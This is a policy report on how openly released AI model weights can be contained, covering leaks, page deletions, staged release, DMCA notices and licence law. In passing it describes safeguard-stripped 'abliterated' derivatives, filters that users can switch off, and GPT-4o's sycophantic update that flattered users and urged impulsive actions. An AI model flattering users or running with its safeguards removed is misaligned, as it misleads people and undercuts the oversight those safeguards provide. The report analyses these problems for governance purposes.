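# Containing openly released AI model weights: takedown notices, hash advisories, voluntary patches and action by intermediaries

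## Why published weights cannot be recalled, and how to measure what can still be done

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own or rented computers without further dealings with the developer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a business partner controls, and users send it requests over the internet.

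A published model may need containing because it helps people commit crimes, infringes someone's rights, or has a fault that testing missed. Often the problem is in a version that a third party modified. The developer of a closed model can change it or turn it off, but the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on the platforms that store the files, the companies that run the model for customers, courts, governments, and users, who may not install a corrected version. None of them can recall the files, though some can reduce their use, by a lot for some users and not at all for others.

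### What a release consists of

The page for *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, gives a fair idea of what a developer publishes. OpenAI released this language model in August 2025. In October 2025 the page listed fifteen weight files of between 4 and 5 GB each, about 65 GB in total. It also listed small files that software needs to run the weights: a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on) and a template for formatting conversations. There was also a licence, a 201-byte usage policy and a README that serves as the model page. Two more folders, "original" and "metal", brought the total to 196 GB. This is almost exactly three times the size of the weight files, so each folder probably holds another copy of the model in a different format.

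Most containment measures work on one of these parts. A legal notice relies on the licence or on copyright, a platform takes down the page, and a security warning identifies particular files. But someone with the 65 GB on a portable drive can run the model without the page or the licence. Later changes to the page don't alter that copy either. When OpenAI edited the conversation template after release, people who had already downloaded the old version kept it unless they downloaded the new one.

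Copies spread quickly, and the Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI chose allows this. Some are mirrors, which are unchanged copies on another site. Others are torrents, which users share directly between their own machines, so there is no central host to ask for removal. OpenAI's own instructions for the model give download commands for Hugging Face and for Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on a personal computer. LM Studio's catalogue entry for *gpt-oss-120b* showed about 90,000 downloads in November 2025. Many users never download anything, because companies called inference hosts run the weights on their own machines and sell access. OpenRouter's listing for *gpt-oss-120b* offers a choice of several such hosts, each with its own copy.

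Model weights also circulate as altered copies. A quantized copy stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory, and its files no longer match the originals. A derivative is a model made by training an existing model further (fine-tuning), merging two models, editing the weights or attaching a small add-on called an adapter. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) draws on a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million model entries and 3.02 million recorded parent-child links between them. Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen.

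People also build new models from derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones as models passed from parent to child, while model pages grew shorter and more often came from templates. These changes to model pages make it harder to recognise a derivative by its description.

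These descendants include safeguard-stripped models, which somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Uploaders often label them "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

### What the developer of a closed model can do

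On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair. By Sunday staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or know about the fault.

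Casper and colleagues compare this episode with gpt-oss-120b, which by their count had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to. How many people adopt such updates is a separate problem.

A more drastic case came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government directive to suspend access by any foreign national. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so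 it turned both models off for everybody.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic had trained it to catch the technique for getting round the model's safeguards that had concerned the government (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of approved US organisations.

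Anthropic therefore did three things in under three weeks that no publisher of weights can do. It ended all use of a model, it restored use to some customers and withheld it from others, and it put a new filter in front of everyone who came back. The filter is worth dwelling on, because developers can and do publish filters alongside open weights. As Casper and colleagues point out, a user who runs the model can disable them trivially. A commentary in the National Law Review called the American government's power over closed models an "off switch" and observed that the leading Chinese models, which people can download and host anywhere, are free of it. (The legal basis for the June letter is a question for the later discussion of government orders.)

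OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that the company would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. To test this risk before release, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological, chemical and cyber harm, and concluded that the resulting model stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats developers who publish weights and developers whose weights leak alike, since neither can shut down the systems that others build.

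### Irreversible for whom

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues describe the release of model weights as irreversible. They list five properties that distinguish open-weight models, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats the list. Two are losses of control: the developer cannot rescind access, and cannot monitor or moderate use. The other three (broader access, greater customisability, and the ability to adapt and run a model locally) are the reasons people want open weights. It is hard to see how a developer could regain control without removing these benefits.

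Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are slightly more hopeful in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts. They agree that nobody can roll back all existing copies of weights once they are public, but add that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which makes copies harder to find and creates "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". They write that motivated people can still obtain the model if somebody has rehosted it or stored it locally.

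The evidence for the barrier is thin. Bengio and colleagues cite only the Hugging Face page of GPT-4chan, a language model that Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from the message board 4chan. One model page cannot show how many would-be users gave up and how many found the files elsewhere. Still, the claim is plausible, and another observation in the same chapter supports it: many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip a model's safeguards themselves. Such users depend on somebody else's ready-made derivative, and may well stop looking if it isn't easy to find.

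A measure can affect existing copies, which people already hold, or new downloads. Removing a model's page affects only new downloads, as do most other measures, so their effect depends heavily on timing. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a typical model is removed in its third month, most of the people who wanted it will already have it. The exceptions tend to be the important models. For example, gpt-oss-120b still had millions of monthly downloads well after its first six weeks.

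The other distinction is between kinds of holder, which for most purposes fall into four groups. Companies run models in products, often through an inference host. They are easy to identify and contact, and usually have a lawyer who wants to avoid a legal dispute, so they are the easiest to influence even when they already have the files. Hobbyists run models at home, often as quantized copies made by other volunteers. Most mean no harm, but they have little reason to read a security advisory, and some will re-upload a removed model because they object to the removal. Casual misusers want something harmful and will use whatever they find in a search. Determined misusers keep their own copies, can fine-tune a model or pay someone who can, and expect platforms to act against them.

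The same measure can therefore succeed almost fully with one group and fail completely with another, so people cannot settle whether takedowns "work" without specifying which group they mean.

### Reach

We can roughly distinguish these cases by each measure's reach, which is the share of the relevant copies or uses that the measure changes. Reach is the product of four factors.

reach = (share of use that passes the point of action) × (chance that the copy is recognised) × (chance that the party told complies) × (share of users who do not find a substitute)

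This calculation is a way to compare routes, not an established formula from the research literature, and for most routes at least one of the four numbers is a guess. Multiplying them is valid only if each number applies to what is left after the earlier ones. For example, the chance of compliance must be measured only for copies that somebody has already recognised.

The point of action is wherever somebody can intervene, such as a download page, an inference host's servers or an app store. Intervening there doesn't affect use that bypasses it. Recognition depends on how the intervening party identifies a model. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, reliably identifies an exact copy but misses a quantized one, because changing any part of a file changes its hash. Compliance depends on law, commercial interest and sometimes the opinions of whoever handles the request.

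The substitute factor is the one people most often forget. Even if a measure removes a model completely, little changes when users can do the same thing with another model the next day. The Fable 5 affair illustrates this, even though that model was closed. Anthropic tested whether other models could find the software vulnerabilities at issue, and reported that several less capable ones could, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result because it was disputing the order, but whether other models can do the same thing is the right question to ask about any removal.

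All the numbers in this worked example are invented. Suppose a platform removes a model stripped of its safeguards, and we want to measure the effect on casual misusers who do not yet have it. Of these, 90% would look for it on that platform. The platform's staff recognise 80% of the copies there and miss the rest, which are listed under other names. They take down 95% of the copies they recognise. Of the users who then find nothing, 70% give up and 30% get something equivalent elsewhere.

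0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.48

So the removal stops a little under half of this group. The result is typical of such chains, because multiplying several fairly good numbers gives a much lower one. Getting more people to give up would help more than improving compliance. Perfect compliance would lift reach only to about 0.50. If the share who give up rose from 70% to 90%, perhaps because other platforms removed the same model in the same week, reach would rise to about 0.62.

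If a person has the file on a computer with no internet connection, the share of their use that passes through the platform is zero, so reach is zero whatever the other three factors are. For a determined misuser without a copy, the first three factors might be as high as before, but if only 5% of such people fail to find a substitute, reach is about 0.03.

Overall reach is the average across groups, weighted by each group's share of the harmful use. If existing holders account for 60% of that use and casual newcomers for the other 40%, the removal in the example changes about 19% of the total (0.4 × 0.48). Even this figure may overstate the benefit, because reach counts uses, and some uses do far more damage than others. Where the main worry is a nuisance that thousands of people could cause, such as abusive images, stopping half of the casual newcomers is a real gain. Where the main worry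 is a rare catastrophe, a few determined people may account for nearly all the expected harm, and a measure can have considerable reach but barely reduce that harm.

### Where downloads concentrate

Downloads of open-weight models are concentrated in a small number of models, which favours central action. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million public models, and the 200 most downloaded (0.01%) account for 49.6% of all downloads on the platform. About half of the models there have fewer than 200 downloads each in total.

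This helps with the first factor in the product. A developer or regulator who wants to affect a widely used model has one dominant page to deal with, and the platform's staff could review 200 popular models by hand, which would be impossible for two million. A warning on such a page, a changed default version or a block on new downloads would affect a large part of the traffic at once.

However, the figure is based on download counts, which don't show how many people use a model because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Hugging Face notes that this inflates the counts of small models in particular. Most downloads are also of small models. While gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million, a size used for jobs like search and document tagging. So a good part of the concentrated half consists of models that nobody is likely to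 want contained.

A derivative with its safeguards removed is more likely to be in the other half, on one of very many pages, and its maker can upload it again under a new name. Downloads have also been shifting in that direction. Independent developers, many of whom quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models, accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. When the original developer withdraws its page, users of these redistributed versions may not notice.

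## Withdrawing a release and restricting who may download

A developer fully controls only its own distribution channel. There it can decide who gets the weights and on what terms, publish in stages, and delete its page if something goes wrong. How well these controls work depends mostly on whether anyone outside the developer already has a copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give guidance on these choices in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

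### Application forms and licences

The lightest control is a licence screen, where the user accepts terms before the download starts. It turns nobody away, although it may deter a company that can't accept the terms. With an application form, the developer reviews each request and can refuse it. Either way, a user who is given access gets the complete files. Anyone who later gets the files from that user fills in no form and may never see the licence. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often go missing when people upload derivatives.

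Meta used an application form to restrict access to LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta began offering the weights on 24 February 2023 to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations who agreed to a noncommercial licence, and considered applications case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a link on 4chan to a torrent of the whole package. Other users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. Meta acknowledged that people had tried to get round the approval process, but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

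The files were useful to ordinary people almost at once. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook, and another user ran the largest on a single data-centre chip. Bigger models are harder to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculate that even at reduced precision, Meta's later Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000. If a model of that size leaked, most recipients couldn't run it at home, though they could rent the machines.

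Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said that he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the application process itself, not the torrent, had allowed a use that Meta presumably did not have in mind.

Leaks are hard to prevent by vetting because one leaker is enough. If each recipient independently has a probability p of leaking the files, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is:

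chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, is one in a thousand (an invented figure, and probably too low for a model that many people want). With 20 recipients the chance of a leak is about 2%, with 100 it is nearly 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. If stricter vetting halves p, the chance with 1,000 recipients is still 39%. A gated download can therefore work for a small group of testers, but a developer who wants to serve a whole research community should expect the weights to leak.

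### What staged release buys

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights last. Typically, a few outside testers first try the model in a controlled setting. Customers then use it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Until it publishes the weights, the developer has the same powers as the developer of a closed model. Solaiman and colleagues note that an API provider can identify users, limit how much they use the model, and block them at any time.

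Z.AI released GLM-5.3 roughly in this way in August 2026. It first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, citing dual-use risks (the same abilities can serve defenders and attackers). It then opened broader access and the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

The main benefit of offering a model through an API before releasing its weights is time in which the developer can still withdraw it. During that time, the developer can monitor how many people use the model, what they use it for and which safeguards fail, and can fix a fault for all users at once. Defenders can also use the time to prepare. If WizardLM 2, discussed below, had spent two weeks behind an API, Microsoft could have noticed the missing test and switched the model off without having to track down copies.

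The GLM-5.3 case is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The account comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write, and it relies on the company's own release statement. Z.AI also later published the model in full, so the case doesn't show whether a developer would stop at an intermediate stage when rivals are releasing models and customers are waiting.

There is also a technical limit to what API use can reveal, because it mostly shows how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. After publication, anyone with the skill can remove them, so a month without incidents on the API is little evidence of how the model could then be misused. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own model before release, by fine-tuning and editing the weights, to find out what a well-resourced misuser could get from it. They also recommend new tests whenever the mode of release changes,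 which would include the step from API to download.

Their framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can fully publish a green model immediately, but should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. If a published model later turns out to be red, it is too late to suspend the release, and the authors can only recommend shifting the response to the wider ecosystem, including hosting platforms and the companies that deploy the model.

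For a yellow model, the framework's options include "controlled download for approved users", access for vetted researchers and staged release. The LLaMA leak suggests that controlled download deserves more suspicion than the others, because a researcher who has the files can share them by torrent, which isn't possible when querying the model on the developer's servers. The important step in a staged release is therefore the first transfer of weights to anyone outside the developer, which may come well before the official publication date.

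### Deleting the official page

Microsoft withdrew its language model WizardLM 2 about as fast as one can expect. Its researchers published the model in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required "toxicity testing" step. By then, several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The developers apologised on X, saying they had forgotten the test and would run it before releasing the model again, as reported in teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM 2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*.

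Deleting WizardLM 2 reduced the number of people who got it from Microsoft. But once somebody re-uploads a model, newcomers can download it again, so it matters little how many people had saved the files. The deletion also left Microsoft without a page of its own where it could warn users that the model had not passed its tests.

Two years later, in 2026, another Microsoft model was withdrawn. Mage-Flow generates and edits images, and with 4 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a good home computer. Events unfolded roughly as follows.

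- 22 July: Microsoft released six versions of the model on Hugging Face, according to the README of Microsoft's *Mage* code repository.
- By 25 July: natalie5, in *Mage-Flow-Base*, had duplicated one of the official repositories, and SceneWorks, in *Mage-Flow*, had uploaded a 17.5 GB copy of another.
- By 26 July: Comfy Org's *Mage-Flow* offered repackaged and quantized files for ComfyUI, a program for running image models.
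- 28 July: Microsoft's *Mage-Flow-Base* page was still up.
- 29 or 30 July: the official pages disappeared. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a short and unsigned summary, was already reporting missing pages on 29 July. M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*, whose mirror is an unmodified copy, gives a date of around 30 July for a download made just before the removal.
- 26 August: ComfyUI's *Mage-Flow* guide still gave download links to Comfy Org's files and offered to run the model on the company's cloud service.
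- 8 September: at least one copy, *Mage Flow* on Hugging Face, remained online.

So several complete copies existed days before the deletion, and the deletion prompted people to share more copies. Microsoft had chosen the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files, but added in the README that the models were for research only and not for products or services. M-vdBerg repeats this restriction and promises to remove their mirror if a rights holder asks. ComfyUI's guide lists only the MIT licence.

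Microsoft has given no known explanation for the deletion, and the README does not mention a removal, so it is hard to judge whether the deletion achieved its purpose. It failed to contain the problem if the company had found a dangerous fault, but the surviving copies may not matter to Microsoft if it wanted to stop supporting the model or had a problem with its own paperwork.

The deletion most likely to have reduced a model's use is that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. The New York company Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. IEEE Spectrum describes the model as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse material. Stanford researchers had called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit images, and one of them, David Thiel, wanted such models withdrawn from distribution.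 ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days before the removal why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models that it no longer maintained.

The deletion inconvenienced users because much software fetches a model by its page address, so instructions that named Runway's page stopped working. A month later, CaioXapelaum (2024), in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, asked ByteDance to correct the code samples for one of its models. Another user, aki0327, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, could not find the page or accept the licence, and asked for access so they could train a version of the model. Someone replied with the address of a copy.

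That copy belongs to a community group. In November 2025, its Hugging Face page, *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads for the main model and 476,000 for a version that fills in parts of an image. The group had uploaded the files by 7 September 2024, at most nine days after Runway's deletion. A second archive, Comfy Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, includes a file whose hash matches Runway's original, so users can check that they have exactly the same model.

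These numbers do not show whether use fell, because there is no count for Runway's page just before the deletion. Use may have fallen, since some people who met the error message presumably gave up or moved to a newer generator. But 2.36 million downloads more than a year later, even allowing for automated ones, show that use did not come close to ending. Runway deleted a page through which a great deal of use passed, but an identical model was available on the same site.

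These cases probably make deletion look less effective than it is. All three models were popular or newsworthy enough for people to save them. When an owner deletes a little-used model, there may well be nobody who wants to re-upload it. Such a deletion leaves no mirror or news story, so a search for examples misses it. Deletion may therefore work quite often on obscure models, but developers should assume that it won't work on widely used ones.

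### The cost to legitimate researchers

Researchers bear much of the burden of these controls, and a leak can make their position worse. After the LLaMA leak, a Stanford team fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. They announced the result, Alpaca, but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. People who used the torrent did not have to wait for such a discussion. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

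Application forms also favour people with the right employer. Meta's eligible groups had no obvious place for independent researchers, however competent. The number of honest applicants Meta refused or kept waiting is unknown, so it isn't possible to weigh the harm to them against the harm the form prevented in the one week it was effective.

API access helps only some of the people who are waiting, such as those who want to compare the model's answers with another model's. Some interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, needs the weights themselves, and so do outside audits that test how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards. A provider can also change the model behind an API without notice, which makes experiments difficult to repeat. A developer can reduce these problems by giving a few audit teams early access on its own secured machines.

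Deletion harms research already under way. Comfy Org says it preserves Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly so that people can test old models, and M-vdBerg gives research as the reason for the Mage-Flow mirror. Mirrors are an imperfect replacement, though. M-vdBerg provides checksums for the files but left the field for Microsoft's version number blank, so a researcher trying to reproduce someone else's result may not know whether they both used the same version.

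The case for accepting these drawbacks is much stronger before the first leak than after it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued at the time of LLaMA that wide distribution of models with unknown capabilities means "rolling the dice" on someone discovering a dangerous one. A delay of some weeks to look for such capabilities is a modest burden if the weights are still secure. Once the weights are on a torrent, a refusal mainly affects people willing to apply and some casual users who would never bother with a torrent. Unless those casual users are a serious concern, a developer in Meta's position has little reason to keep refusing qualified researchers.

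## Legal notices against copies and derivatives

When a developer deletes its own page, copies usually survive on other people's pages. The developer cannot delete those, but it can demand that the company storing the files remove them. In the United States, the standard way to do this is a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Sending one requires no lawsuit and little money, and the host may act within a day. However, it is unclear whether the developer of an AI model has the rights that the law requires the sender to have.

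### From notice to restoration

The procedure exists because hosts would otherwise face large claims over their users' uploads. GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* puts the possible damages at up to $150,000 for a single claim of infringement. The DMCA therefore offers hosts a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users upload, provided they follow the notice rules. On GitHub, where people store software projects in folders called repositories, the steps are roughly as follows.

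1. The copyright owner checks that it owns the work and that the upload is unauthorised. It should also consider fair use and any licence it has granted.
2. The owner or an agent sends a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swears under penalty of perjury that it may act for the owner.
3. If the complaint covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some files, the uploader gets about one business day to change them.
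4. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, which claims that the removal was a mistake. Perhaps the sender doesn't own the copyright, or forgot that the uploader has a licence. The uploader has to give contact details and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
5. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to sue and send GitHub a copy of the complaint. Otherwise GitHub restores the files.

GitHub checks whether a notice meets the formal requirements and leaves the merits to the two parties. Hugging Face has a similar process. In its content policy as of May 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, it promises to check that a notice meets the legal requirements and isn't abusive, then inform the uploader and disable the content. After a valid counter-notice, the sender of the original notice has 14 US business days to take legal action. ConductAtlas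 points out that the policy sets no deadline for the initial removal or the restoration.

These waiting periods matter more for models than for most files. Fourteen business days is nearly three weeks, and interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. A notice sent at launch could therefore keep a page offline for about half of that time, even if the sender has no valid claim and never sues. This helps a developer trying to contain a dangerous model, but it equally helps anyone who wants to suppress a rival's release.

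Danger itself is no ground for a notice. GitHub accepts only copyright complaints through this process and has separate ones for trademarks and sensitive data. If a derivative helps people to make weapons, its developer can use the DMCA only if the derivative also infringes a copyright. People harmed by the derivative usually own no rights in its weights, so they can't use the procedure against it at all. (A host may still remove the model under its own rules, which is a separate route.)

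In March 2026 the US Supreme Court weakened hosts' incentive to comply with takedown notices. The case, Cox v. Sony, was about an internet provider's liability for its customers' infringement. A company is now liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it intended to, meaning it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor objected that this removes any meaningful incentive to earn the safe harbour (Holland & Knight, 2026).

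Her worry probably applies less to a site that stores models than to a company that only provides an internet connection. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) notes that a platform may still be directly liable when it hosts and distributes content itself. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the DMCA for extra protection. So the large hosts will probably go on honouring notices, though a host that wants to resist one has a better argument than it had in 2025.

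### Copyright in weights

A copyright takedown notice requires a copyrighted work, and model weights may not be one. Courts protect program code, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent for weights and considers protection unlikely.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue in detail against copyright protection for model weights. US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refuses to register works generated wholly by AI, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld its refusal to register a picture whose applicant had named a machine as the sole author (Thaler v. Perlmutter, described in Holland & Knight's *Copyrightability And Infringement*). Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning covers weights. A developer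 chooses the data and the training method, but an algorithm then sets billions of numbers, and no person decides whether a particular one should be 0.1 or 0.2. The Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley see a developer training a model as being in much the same position.

Another objection to claiming copyright in weights is that copyright doesn't cover procedures, systems or methods of operation, however somebody writes them down. Weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, which would leave them unprotected even if a human had chosen every number.

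The best argument that copying weights infringes copyright is probably an analogy with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copying object code is infringement even though people can't read it, and someone who re-uploads a model copies its weights exactly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

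Another reply is that training involves a lot of human judgement. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make someone the author of the weights. The 2026 appeal ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS could give a developer some support. The court called the originality requirement an "extremely low" bar and held that editors' short summaries of points in judicial opinions met it, because the editors had chosen what to include and how to express it (National Law Review's *Westlaw Headnotes Meet AI Training*).

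But those editors wrote the sentences they wanted to protect, while a developer's choices determine the numbers in the file only indirectly. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that scraping everything available on the internet is a creative selection. The argument for protection looks strongest for a model that somebody fine-tuned on a small set of examples they wrote or picked by hand. It is weaker for the large general models that developers are most likely to want to contain.

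In principle, a developer could also train a model to memorise works the developer owns, then claim that the weights contain copies of them. Henderson and Lemley find this technically dubious. They also expect developers to avoid it, because AI companies are defending themselves in court against authors who say that models contain copies of their works.

Courts have begun to rule on that last dispute, with conflicting results. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a case brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court found that song lyrics were "reproducibly included" in OpenAI's models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London held on 4 November 2025 that an image model was not an "infringing copy" because it had never contained or stored a copy of the works, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues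 First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the two rulings as directly contradictory on model weights. The London case was on appeal in February 2026. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026) reports a preliminary Munich ruling on 31 July 2026 in a similar case against Suno, a music generator.

None of these rulings decides whether a developer owns its weights. The American cases in Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) don't decide this either; they are about training on other people's works. If other courts follow Munich, a songwriter could have a stronger legal basis for removing an open-weight model than the company that trained it. Rights holders can already get models removed without a judgment. TorrentFreak's *LLM Taken Down Following Legal Pressure from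 Anti-Piracy Group* (2025) reported that the language model GEITje was taken down in January 2025 after pressure from an anti-piracy group.

Developers have some reason to leave unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Until a court rules, a developer sending a takedown notice can honestly state a good-faith belief that it owns a copyright. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the developer has to either sue or let the files return, and losing the lawsuit would undermine any later notices. Henderson and Lemley add that companies that trained on scraped data are unsympathetic plaintiffs when they complain about other people's copying.

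### Licences and trademarks

A licence gives people permission to use a model, often with conditions. If copyright protects the weights, someone who copies them in breach of a condition tied to that permission infringes the copyright, and the developer can send a DMCA notice. If there is no copyright, the licence may still be a binding contract, but a DMCA notice is not a remedy for breach of contract, so the developer would have to sue.

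A developer could enforce its licence terms only against people who had agreed to them, as Henderson and Lemley point out. Clicking "accept" on Meta's official Llama page binds a user to the terms, but someone who got the same files from a re-upload may not be bound.

A US court might refuse to enforce the terms even against someone who agreed to them. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims, that would recreate copyright where Congress chose not to grant it. Courts disagree about how far this goes. Many follow ProCD v. Zeidenberg, a 1996 decision under which almost any contract claim survives. But in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control copying, which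 is a matter for copyright law.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under this doctrine. Terms against harmful use have a better chance because they restrict how people use a model rather than whether they copy it. This is mildly good news for containment, but as of December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over such terms.

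Meta's Llama licences contain terms that users can breach. The Llama 4 text in ScanCode LicenseDB forbids impersonating people without consent and producing fake reviews, and requires those who build on the model to tell their users about known dangers. It also withholds the rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from users based in the EU. Under the Llama licence text published by CrowdStrike, people own the modifications they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original materials. If weights count as property, Meta can therefore claim that a derivative still contains material it owns.

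The same licence allows people to use the name "Llama" only to comply with its naming rule for derivatives. This gives Meta a possible trademark claim against someone who uses the name for anything else, such as presenting an upload as an official release. Such a claim does little for containment, because the uploader can change the name and keep the weights online. The new name may make the model harder for casual users to find, but it will also make it harder for Meta to find.

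Under an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, the developer has almost nothing to enforce. Both let anyone copy, modify and redistribute the model for any purpose, as long as they keep the licence text and certain notices. Apache also requires people to mark the files they changed, and its copyright permission is irrevocable. So uploading a version of gpt-oss-120b with the safeguards removed doesn't breach the licence's conditions if the upload includes the licence text and required notices. An uploader who left these out can quickly add them.

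OpenAI could hardly send a notice in that situation, because it would have to state a good-faith belief that the copy was unauthorised. Separate usage rules don't help if they never become conditions of the licence. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and a few under MIT, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that the model pages don't refer to its usage policy. Qwen has so many derivatives that the original developer has almost no legal control over a large part of the ecosystem.

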